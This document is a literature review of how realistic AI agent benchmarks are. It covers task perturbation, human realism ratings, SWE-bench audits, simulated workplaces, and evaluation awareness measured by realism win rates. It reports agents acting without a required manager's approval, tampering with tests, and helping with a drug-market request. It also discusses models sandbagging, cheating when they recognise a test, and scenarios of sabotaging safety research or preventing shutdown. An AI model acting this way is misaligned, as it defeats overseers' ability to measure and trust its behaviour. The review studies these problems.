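In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) rate changes to a task instead of whole tasks. Their software analyzes how an agent completed a task and identifies something the agent assumed, such as that it had permission to save files in a certain folder. It then creates a version of the task in which that assumption is false, without changing the instructions or the scorer. The agent has to discover the problem and find another way to complete the task.

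Each change must pass an AI judge that scores its plausibility, meaning whether it could happen when people really use such agents. The new version of the task must also work as intended, so the original solution must fail, an adapted solution must succeed, and an AI agent must complete the task at least once. The software also examines the agent's attempts to confirm that it encountered the change and adapted to it, and rejects versions in which the agent cheated.

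The distinction is useful because a single realism rating would not show which part of a task had a problem. For example, losing permission to save files is plausible, but a badly built version might make the task impossible. Another task might work properly but depend on something that would never happen in an office.

Singh and colleagues discard versions that don't work, but they use the plausibility scores to balance their test sets, so the sets may still include unlikely changes. GPT-5.5 runs all of the software's components. If it also judges plausibility, it is rating its own ideas, and a comparison with human raters, as suggested for GPT-5.4, would be useful here too.

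The changes reduced seven models' average success rate from 84% to 53% on the easiest of three sets of tasks, and from 56% to 40% on the hardest. Each pair of tasks differs in one planned way, so this is stronger evidence that an unexpected condition can cause failure than METR's comparison is. But Singh and colleagues kept only changes that defeated the original solution, so the drop doesn't show how much an average surprise at work would lower success rates.

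### Asking people whether a test is realistic

Other evaluators simply ask people how realistic their tests are. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, wrote 904 scenarios to test whether models behave honestly and safely under pressure. They recruited 100 people with AI expertise and had five of them rate each of 100 scenarios on five questions:

| Question | Average rating, from 1 to 5 |
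|---|---|
| Is it clear what the user wants? | 4.35 |
| Is it important for AI to handle this well? | 4.23 |
| Does the scenario test the intended behavior? | 4.17 |
| Does the exchange feel natural? | 3.91 |
| Is this likely to happen in real use? | 3.86 |

Petrova and Burden call the average across all five questions, 4.10, "overall realism", but only the last two questions are directly about realism, and they average 3.89. Including clarity could raise the scores of unrealistic scenarios, since real requests are often unclear. The lower rating for likelihood may not be a flaw, because some scenarios are deliberate attacks that few users would try.

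The researchers don't report how much the raters agreed about realism. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for a separate group that scored the models' behavior, but people can agree about how well a model behaved and still disagree about whether the situation was realistic.

What raters see also matters. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values agents act on, psychologists rated environments and tasks separately and found the environments somewhat more realistic (4.50 versus 4.23). They judged the tasks from descriptions, lists of available functions and scoring checklists. A description can sound realistic even if the task would feel artificial to someone doing it.

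*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in a simulated workday among colleagues played by AI models. The paper reports realism judgments from both people who had read the tasks and people who had done them. Two reviewers read each of 99 tasks along with records of agents' attempts, and they judged the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews.

Reviewers answered "realistic" so often that two of them would agree on about 82% of the tasks by chance. The reviews are good evidence that most of the situations seemed realistic, but the total doesn't show whether reviewers agreed on which ones seemed unrealistic.

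In a later check, 54 professionals completed 254 workdays across 36 of the tasks. They rated the workdays' realism 3.8 out of 5 on average, and gave 68% of them a 4 or 5. This seems less favorable than the reviewers' 90%, although the reviewers answered yes or no and saw earlier versions of the tasks. The professionals were also new to the simulated company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time, which may have made the workdays feel less realistic.

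Barres and colleagues also asked the professionals whether they would have done in their own jobs the things the test required but they had failed to do. The professionals answered yes or probably for 204 of the 286 failures they explained. This question connects the rating to the target work more directly than a general impression of realism does, though people may overestimate how well they do their own jobs.

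### Labeling unclear tasks and then removing them

The largest of these rating efforts aimed to find unfair tasks rather than realistic ones. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers rated 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. They used scales from 0 to 3 to rate how unclear each description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the task was unsuitable. Before starting, each developer had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labeled.

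Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating instead of the average. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had unclear descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of the tasks and chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. Keeping the most severe rating catches more flaws but also removes more good tasks. If each developer wrongly rejected 10% of good tasks, and their errors were independent, the three would together reject about 27% of them.

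In one rejected task, a user reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. The description left unclear whether this was a fault, but the hidden test required the program to display a warning with specific wording, which the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the software that worked best with it, compared with 16% in the original. The new set contained a larger share of quick tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, so removing unfair tasks seems to have made a large difference. It also removed much of the benchmark's ambiguity. Another solution would have been to let agents ask questions, as developers do.

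The labeling still missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). One hidden test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task's description did not mention.

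These 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the best models were already solving about 81% of it, so faulty tasks could account for much of the remainder. Models that had seen the answers in training also had an advantage on these tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

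OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The audit compared two ways of finding broken tasks. AI agents identified 200, with a researcher making the final decision, and panels of five engineers identified 249. The engineers formed their own view of each task before seeing the AI's analysis, and they more often found several problems in the same task. Both groups examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so neither count includes any broken tasks among the other 445.

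## How closely do agent benchmarks match the work people do?

OpenAI's audits judged tasks one at a time. To check whether a benchmark is representative, evaluators have to compare the whole set of tasks with a description of the work people do.

### Mapping benchmarks onto occupations

The O*NET database provides such a description for the US economy. Wang and colleagues used it to build two classifications. One divides work by occupation, from 23 job families, such as management, down to individual tasks, such as preparing journal entries. The other divides work into 41 detailed skills, which are activities that many jobs share. They collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to list every category a task belonged to. To save money, they sampled from large benchmarks until further tasks added few new categories, so GPT-5 classified only 10,288 tasks.

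Legal work made up only 0.3% of the mapped tasks, although the researchers estimate that 70% of legal work is digital. The tasks also focused mainly on two skills, getting information and working with computers. Few involved interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs.

Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of the occupational classification and 85.4% of the skills. These percentages match 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills. A single task therefore appears to be enough for a whole family to count as covered, which makes coverage a generous measure.

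The paper gives two accounts of how people checked GPT-5's work. In the main text, two people examined 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for occupations and 89.3% for skills. In an appendix, three graduate students examined 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-5 on 92% and 93%. In both accounts, people graded answers GPT-5 had already given, which may have influenced them, just as earlier ratings may influence O*NET's analysts. Some disagreements had no clear answer, since a task such as building a music recommendation system could belong to media or to computing.

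An error rate of around 10% is too small to explain why programming dominates, but it makes the figures for rare categories uncertain. If GPT-5 wrongly assigned even a few legal tasks to other fields, the true share of legal work could be well above 0.3%.

Employment is also only one standard for choosing benchmark tasks. Someone who wants to know whether agents can take over software development has good reason to use mostly programming tasks. The imbalance matters when people read the scores as evidence about work in general.

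### Counting the steps in a task

A task can belong to the right occupation but cover only a small part of the work. Wang and colleagues found that 27% of tasks required a single skill, while 33% required four or more. They also measured complexity using recordings of agents at work. A program groups an agent's clicks and commands into small steps that each have a purpose, then groups those into larger steps. The complexity of a piece of work is the number of small steps it contains. For example, navigating the menus of Google's travel site has a complexity of 2, and implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm has 14.

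This count corresponds only to component complexity, the first of Wood's three dimensions. The researchers left out dependencies and change over time because both are hard to estimate from task descriptions. In the three-file sales report, the count would rise with each request for a file, but it would not show that the report's total depends on colleagues' replies.

The evidence for the measure is weak. The researchers showed a language model pairs of tasks one level apart, and it judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But the sample was small, the model saw only descriptions of the tasks, and the researchers report no human judgments of the same pairs.

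Some of the complexity levels also look odd. Searching a project's introductory file for instructions has a complexity of 8, while writing functions to load and prepare three datasets has a complexity of 4. The agent may have searched the file inefficiently, in which case the number reflects the agent as much as the task. If the counts are roughly right, though, benchmarks are limited in complexity as well as range, since most tasks outside computing, business and office work had a complexity of 6 or less.

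### Six kinds of organizational difficulty

Counting steps also doesn't measure organizational difficulty, which Barres and colleagues distinguish from technical difficulty in *Harder than the Task*. They divided the organizational conditions of work into six dimensions and checked 522 prominent benchmarks for them. The sample came from two public indices, conference papers that received awards or prominent slots, and benchmarks that at least two of five leading AI companies report for their models.

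| Dimension | What it concerns | Benchmarks that claim it | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | How the task depends on other people's activities | 19 (4%) | A simulated user or human collaborator |
| Information | Who has the necessary knowledge, and whether sources conflict | 66 (13%) | Conflicting sources |
| Authority | Who may decide, approve or override | 27 (5%) | Written rules |
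| Timing | When and in what order things must happen | 34 (7%) | An order set by a process |
| Incentives | Whether people's goals differ, and what consequences they face | 44 (8%) | An adversary or attacker |
| Changing conditions | Whether the situation changes during the work | 45 (9%) | Changes that happen by themselves |

A benchmark "mentions" a dimension if its paper discusses that dimension anywhere, even as a limitation. It "claims" the dimension if the paper describes it as part of the benchmark's tasks, environment or scoring. It "measures" the dimension if the paper reports a separate result for it. For example, if a paper describes a task that requires an agent to get a manager's approval, the benchmark claims the authority dimension. It measures that dimension only if the paper also reports a result such as how often agents acted without approval. Without a separate result,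 a low score could reflect either a failure to get approval or poor technical work.

Of the papers, 60% mentioned at least one dimension, 23% claimed at least one and 16% measured at least one. τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents, measures one by comparing agents that act alone with agents that must guide a user through some of the steps. Having to guide the user reduced success by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini, two older OpenAI models.

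Benchmarks that claim to cover a dimension usually include only a simple form of it. For example, colleagues hold the missing knowledge in only 4 of the 66 benchmarks that claim to cover the information dimension. But coverage is increasing. Only 1 of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023 claimed to cover any dimension, compared with 42 of the 129 from 2026.

Barres and colleagues also examined 523 conference benchmarks about organizations or games, and 77% claimed at least one dimension. So such tests exist, but few are among the best known.

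### How reliable is the 23%?

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labeled each benchmark based on its paper, or on a web page or report if there was no paper. It had to support every positive label with a quotation, and the researchers removed labels whose quotations a program could not find in the text. This check catches invented quotations but not passages that the model misinterpreted or missed.

When the researchers repeated the model's coding for 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94% of the "claim" labels. Much of that agreement may be due to chance, because few labels are positive. The model found 235 claims out of a possible 3,132 (six dimensions for each of 522 benchmarks), or 7.5%. If the 94% includes negative labels and the 40 benchmarks were typical, chance would produce 86% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.57. Two runs of the same model can also make the same mistakes.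 The researchers refined their definitions after reviewing the model's output, but they don't describe comparing its labels with those of people who coded the papers independently.

The coding is also based on the benchmarks' papers rather than their tasks. A benchmark may require approvals that its paper never mentions, or its paper may claim to cover a dimension that appears in only a few tasks. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which sells AI evaluation services and could benefit from a finding that existing tests are incomplete.

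Like METR's messiness scores, the 23% also lacks a comparison with real work, because Barres and colleagues did not code a sample of jobs.

### Tasks from professionals' finished work

One way to make tasks realistic is to have professionals base them on work they have already done. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 such tasks, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks cover 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Each task consists of a request, often with files, and a product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. An expert needs about seven hours on average to complete one.

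This method gave GDPval unusually broad coverage. In Wang and colleagues' mapping, its 220 public tasks covered 11 of the 23 job families, and no other benchmark covered more. But GDPval leaves out work that requires communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or personal data. Its prompts also include the full context, and scores fell when the prompts included less of it. Barres and colleagues found no claim that GDPval covers any of their six dimensions.

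Experts compared AI models' work with human work without being told which was which, spending more than an hour on each comparison. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. If the experts had only picked winners, and each side had won half the time, 71% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues reduced the noise from this disagreement by collecting nine comparisons per task for each model. But they could not fully hide where the work came from, because models have recognizable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

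For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers instead. The 240 projects include architecture, product design and game development, and most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each has a written brief, the input files and the freelancer's product. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours. Mazeika and colleagues found that these times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs, which is a rare direct comparison between a benchmark and the work it represents.

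But tasks that match real work in length can still differ from it in content. The researchers excluded 21 of Upwork's 64 categories because the work was physical, took time to show results or was hard to view on their evaluation platform. They also dropped projects that required interaction with people, and only 23 categories remained in the final set. Freelancers often have to ask clients what they want, but these agents receive a brief with everything they need.

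Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's product as the commissioned work. They agreed more than 94% of the time, but the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate therefore may not show that evaluators could agree on which projects succeeded.

### Tasks from logged requests

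Logs of what people ask agents to do are another source of tasks. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 200 tasks from user sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform. For each task, it restores the conversation and files as they were just before the user made the request. It also simulates a faulty workplace, with missing software, irrelevant files and network failures.

The requests are real, but the researchers made them less typical. They discarded simple sessions, and when a user had clarified a request over several messages, they merged those messages into one complete instruction. Reviewers then removed tasks that were still ambiguous. Logs also contain only work that people already choose to give to agents, a limitation that editing can't fix.

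The faults may be less realistic than the requests. Every 45 seconds, the software has a 35% chance of breaking the system that looks up internet addresses, a 45% chance of slowing the connection and losing data, and a 25% chance of blocking certain destinations. In 15 minutes, an agent would face an average of 7 lookup failures, 9 slowdowns with data loss and 5 blocks. Niu and colleagues do not say how often such failures occurred in the original sessions, and most offices probably have fewer.

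DuMate's own agent scored highest with every model tested. With Claude Opus 4.8, it lost less than 2 percentage points when the researchers added many distracting files, while the four other agents lost 9 to 20. DuMate may be better, but the tasks come from its own users, so its developers may have improved it on similar requests. Several of the researchers also work at Baidu.

### Simulated organizations

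Evaluators can restore a task's dependence on other people by simulating an organization. CoworkerBench (Barres et al.) simulates workdays in 60 occupations, with work arriving by email, chat and calendar. The simulated colleagues act only when the agent contacts them or affects their work, or when a script gives them a turn. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds. These rules make runs more comparable.

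In one task, the agent manages a television station's schedule and has to move an advertiser's program. It must get the sales manager's agreement before offering the advertiser a new time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke this rule in two of three runs, although the email was easy to write.

Across the benchmark, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work but only 69.7% of those on their relationships with other people. Part of this gap exists because the researchers deliberately kept the technical work easy. The researchers accepted 100 of the 3,354 candidate tasks written by AI agents, and at least one of four models had failed each accepted task. The scores therefore do not measure the share of ordinary workdays an agent could handle.

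CoworkerBench also leaves out much of what happens in organizations. Each task covers one day at a small organization, and colleagues coordinate with each other only through the agent or the script. When the researchers changed which model played the colleagues, no agent's success rate changed significantly. This suggests that the results do not depend on that choice, but all the models might still be more patient or cooperative than people.

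*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays, each with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and a company handbook. The agent has routine duties and a project that requires work from colleagues in other departments. According to a comparison of similar benchmarks by Barres et al., the simulated colleagues' lines are written in advance. Fixed lines make a test easier to repeat, but the colleagues may not be able to answer unexpected questions.

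Simulated companies also usually lack a past. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) points out that some earlier ones contain only the systems and data their tasks need, without a history of operations or the different views that employees have of a company. An agent in such a company may find the right file more easily than an employee would, because there are few irrelevant files.

Simulation lets evaluators change organizational conditions while keeping the technical work the same. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gives agents 101 programming assignments in an organization with 26 simulated colleagues, who know different parts of what the software should do. The two best models passed about 63% of the software tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When two models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, received all the requirements at the start, the share of tests they passed rose by about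 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments. Difficulty gathering information from colleagues therefore explains some of the failed tests, but agents also failed to complete assignments when they had all the requirements.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

| Benchmark | What the score counts | Highest score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Products that experts rate as good as or better than a professional's | 47.6% | October 2025 |
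| Remote Labor Index | Projects that a reasonable client would accept | 2.5% | October 2025 |
| DuMateBench | Average of automatic checks (30%) and an AI judge's ratings (70%) | 85.5% | August 2026 |
| CoworkerBench | Workdays that pass every check, on a single run | 68.2% | November 2026 |
| ORGWorld | Workdays with every duty completed and no prohibited action | 69.6% | December 2026 |

The October 2025 scores come from models that are now several generations old, but the difference between the scores is still informative. Both benchmarks used professionals' own work and compared the agents' products with human ones, and the best results were 47.6% and 2.5%. Projects in the Remote Labor Index took people about four times as long on average as those in the other benchmark and included more design and media work. Even when designers start from real work, their other choices can greatly change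 the scores.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark counts success. DuMateBench gives partial credit, so an agent can score well without fully completing many tasks. ORGWorld gives no credit for a day with one missed duty. Of the 18 models tested on it, 13 scored below 20%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.6%. On CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% in all three.

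## Can the model under test tell the test from real use?

A model under test may recognize that a simulated company is part of a test, even if the company closely resembles a real one. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness".

### When believability matters

Believability matters more for tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it would sabotage a project it objects to, than for tests of what it can do. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that recognizing such a test could distort the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it suspects someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which models' explicit reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehavior, and removing that reasoning could increase it.

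Believability matters less for tests of ability, because an agent that recognizes METR's file-conversion task as a test still has to work out the conversion rules. But Li and colleagues name two exceptions. A model may "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it could, perhaps because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Its score then understates its ability. A model may also use its knowledge that it is in a test to cheat, for instance by searching for a published answer, and its score then overstates its ability.

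### Remarks and direct questions

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model remarks, unprompted, that its situation looks like a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave models the role of a research assistant at an AI company and opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

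Researchers usually treat the rate at which models say they may be in a test as a lower bound on how often they recognize one, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. This bound is only approximate, since the models often raised the possibility of a test and later worked as if the situation were real.

Counting remarks also takes judgment. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI judges and a person rated 65 transcripts, which record what the user, the model and its tools wrote. The average rating of two strong models had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the person's rating, but GPT-5.4's rating had a correlation of only 0.16 when it rated about 40 other features at the same time.

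Another method, prompted classification, is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, which the researchers chose from a list of 20 because they worked best for that model. A transcript's score is the share of answers that classify it as a test:

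P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

Here K is the number of questions, and each v is 1 if the answer is "test" and 0 if it is "real use". The researchers then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Suppose two test transcripts score 0.8 and 0.4 and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in three of the four test-real pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

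The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Several stronger models have come out since, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

A model's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of tasks from GDPval and a small version of SWE-bench as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked about their origin. Both answers are reasonable, because GDPval's tasks come from professionals' work and are also part of a benchmark.

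The choice of real transcripts also affects the scores. In a separate experiment with six models, the model that produced a real transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in real transcripts' scores. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use.

Li and colleagues treat prompted classification as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

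Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use without questioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a difference in internal activity may not affect the model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on experiments with 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

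### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used comparisons instead of individual ratings. A judge model reads one transcript from a test and one from real use, and decides which is more realistic. It repeats this with many real transcripts:

Realism win rate = pairs in which the judge prefers the test transcript / all pairs

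The judge can be a copy of the model under test. A win rate of 0% means it identifies the test every time, and 10% means it does so in 90% of pairs. At 50%, it judges the test transcript more realistic in half the pairs, so on average it can't tell the test from real use. Above 50%, it judges the test transcript more realistic in most pairs.

Menon, in *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, found that judges compared pairs of transcripts less consistently than they scored single transcripts. If they were equally consistent, the win rate would equal 1 minus the AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.89 would correspond to a win rate of 11%. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 rated 10 test and 10 real transcripts individually, every real transcript had a higher average rating than every test transcript, which implies a win rate of 0%. In direct comparisons, the win rates were 28% to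 45% with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

The order of the transcripts also influenced the judges. Sonnet 4.5 preferred a test transcript 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second, compared with 7 to 9 points for Opus 4.5. Showing each pair in both orders doesn't fully solve this, because a judge that always chose the second transcript would then produce a win rate of exactly 50%, whatever the transcripts contained. A high win rate can therefore result from a poor judge rather than a believable test.

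The score also depends on which real transcripts are used for comparison. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other, it rated chats in which users made harmful requests the least realistic. So even a perfect copy of such a chat would probably score below 50% against ordinary coding sessions.

### Making tests more believable

Many of these studies use Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI model called the auditor invents a scenario from a short instruction, plays the user, and makes up the results of the model's actions. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real software projects, tool definitions and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives). In their scenarios, a user asked for a bug fix and told the model not to change the software's tests, although any correct fix would fail one of them. Across five such scenarios, the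 real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge was much less likely to object that a transcript was "too clean", but slightly more likely to notice inconsistent results, probably because the auditor had more details to track.

Petri also has a realism filter, in which a model scores each of the auditor's actions and sends it back for revision if the score is too low. Ahlqvist and colleagues developed a more thorough method called critique refinement. At every turn, the auditor drafts four versions of its next action. A copy of the model under test criticizes each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy keeps whichever of the two looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four remaining versions compete in a knockout, and the test continues with the winner.

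The researchers tried this on 149 scenarios and compared the results with 40 real transcripts, half of them chats and half coding sessions:

| Model under test | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

These are large relative gains, but Sonnet 4.6 still identified the test in 74% of pairs and Opus 4.8 in 93%. Copies of the same model helped write the tests and then judged them, so the gains might have reflected that model's quirks. But the gains persisted in a check on coding scenarios where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judged each other's transcripts.

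More believable tests also drifted from their intended subject. AI judges rated how well each test followed its original instruction on a scale from 0 to 1, and for GPT-5.5 the average fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The drop was smaller for the other models. GPT-5.5's drop came from its criticism, which mentioned the test's specific purpose only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. In a few cases, GPT-5.5 did routine work until the turns ran out, and the auditor never tested the intended behavior. The gains in win rate held up in scenarios where the tests stayed close to their instructions.

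Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran models inside real AI coding software, such as Claude Code. In coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. But the models spontaneously mentioned being tested no less often, so a change can improve one measure of believability without improving another.

### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

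A model may recognize a test because the environment seems fake or because the task is unusual. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues first held the task constant. They recorded their own institute's use of Claude Code, summarized the tasks, and had an auditor recreate them in a simulated environment. Any difference between the real and recreated sessions should come mainly from the environment. They then changed the task by running the sabotage scenarios in the same kind of environment.

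With ordinary tasks, the models could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones. The best model, the pre-release Opus 4.5, identified the simulated session in 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognized sabotage scenarios as tests much more often, frequently citing the high stakes and sensitive subject. The institute found no confirmed sabotage, but that result is less reassuring because the models could recognize these scenarios as tests.

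Kissane and colleagues found the same limit in a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown. Giving the auditor real materials left the win rate near 0%. Making the scenario more plausible raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%.

Souly and colleagues think some recognition of this kind may be unavoidable, because models rarely face such high-stakes tasks in real use. They also argue that it need not invalidate a test, because models that did face the same tasks in real use would be suspicious there too, so the test would still represent their behavior.

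Good results for the environment may not last as models improve. When Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 real coding sessions, neither of their methods alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The institute's 62% corresponds to a 38% win rate, but the two studies used different software, transcripts and questions.

### How models behave in more believable tests

If models behave differently when they recognize an evaluation, making the evaluation more believable should change the results. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the software's tests in more believable evaluations. But the judge still recognized about two thirds of these evaluations, and the model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

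In the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, critique refinement increased ratings of concerning behavior for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and reduced them for GPT-5.5. These changes are hard to attribute to believability because the method also changed the models' tasks. In one standard test, Sonnet 4.6 learned that it was the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market, and it refused a request nine times. The refined version was more believable, but it also made the harm less obvious, because the instructions resembled those of an ordinary online shop and the user wrote like a regular customer. In that version, Sonnet 4.6 produced a ranked list of sellers before stopping itself a turn later.

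### Believability and human ratings of realism

Professionals rated how realistic CoworkerBench's workdays were, whereas a realism win rate measures whether a model can spot a test. A model may use cues that no worker would notice. For example, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that win rates changed when they put the system prompt before the conversation in the transcript file instead of after it. A worker may also notice problems that the model misses, such as an accounting task that uses the wrong procedure.

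A task may also be believable without representing a real job. A simulated user could ask an agent to sort a music collection, make typing errors and change their mind halfway through. The model might take this for real use, but its success would be weak evidence that it can do office work. Conversely, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labeled real coding sessions as tests.

There is little evidence on whether human and model judgments agree. In early 2025, *Do models know when they are being evaluated* compared its three authors' ratings of how real 198 prompts and transcripts seemed with answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' answers correlated with the average human ratings at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agents' tasks.

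These correlations probably overstate how well models would match people's ratings of realistic-looking tasks. The samples included exam questions and real conversations, which are easy to tell apart. The researchers also often disagreed with each other, and they rated whether each sample looked like a test rather than how closely it resembled a job they knew.

Some cues may matter to both workers and models. In the same project, tasks seemed more real to the models when the requirements changed partway through or the user went back and forth with the agent, both of which are common in real work. Other cues, such as a folder named "testbed", affect believability but have little to do with what the work demands.

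## Does a more lifelike test predict better?

Evaluators usually make tasks more realistic because they expect the scores to be better evidence about real work. Few have tested that expectation for AI agents. Psychologists have tested it for hiring by checking whether tests that resemble a job predict job performance better than tests that don't. Resemblance helps in some cases, but less than many psychologists once believed.

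### Signs and samples

In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell described two ways to use a test. An employer can treat the score as a sign of some general quality, such as when a high score in arithmetic is taken to mean that an applicant would be a good accountant. Or the employer can collect a sample of the work itself, such as by having the applicant write last month's sales report. Wernimont and Campbell preferred samples because they thought past performance was the best predictor of future performance. Smith explains in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (1991) that they advised employers to look for examples of the required behavior in an applicant's work history, and to use a work sample or simulation if they found none.

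Smith reviews several reasons why work samples might predict better. A complex task may require people to combine abilities in ways that separate tests of each ability miss. It also lets people use their normal work habits, and they may try harder if a test looks relevant to the job. But a work sample may identify applicants who have done similar work before, who may not be the most able. This is a particular concern with AI models, because developers can train a model on tasks much like those in a benchmark. The model may then do well on the benchmark without being any better at the rest of the job.

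### Why the estimates for work samples fell

In hiring research, the validity of a test is usually its correlation with a measure of job performance, most often a supervisor's rating. In *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, Hunter and Hunter (1984) estimated an average validity of 0.54 for work samples, slightly above the 0.53 they found for ability tests in entry-level jobs. In a review from the same year, Schmitt and colleagues found a lower average for work samples, 0.32, in the seven studies that measured job performance.

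*A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth et al., 2005) identified several flaws in the older evidence. An influential early review had counted written tests of knowledge and judgment as work samples. In some studies, the people who rated job performance had also given the work sample or knew the scores. Six correlations with this problem averaged 0.69. Other studies compared only the top and bottom thirds of the people they tested, which exaggerates a correlation. If the true correlation is 0.30, leaving out the middle third of test scores raises the measured correlation to about 0.36.

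After excluding such studies, Roth et al. found an average correlation of 0.26. This is too low as an estimate of validity, because supervisors' ratings are unreliable and no test can predict random errors in them. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the performance measure)

Correcting for a reliability of 0.60 raises a correlation of 0.26 to 0.26 / 0.77 ≈ 0.34. Roth et al. assumed a higher reliability of 0.80 for objective measures of performance, which brought the overall figure to 0.33. A validity of 0.33 means test scores account for about 11% of the variation in performance, compared with 29% for a validity of 0.54.

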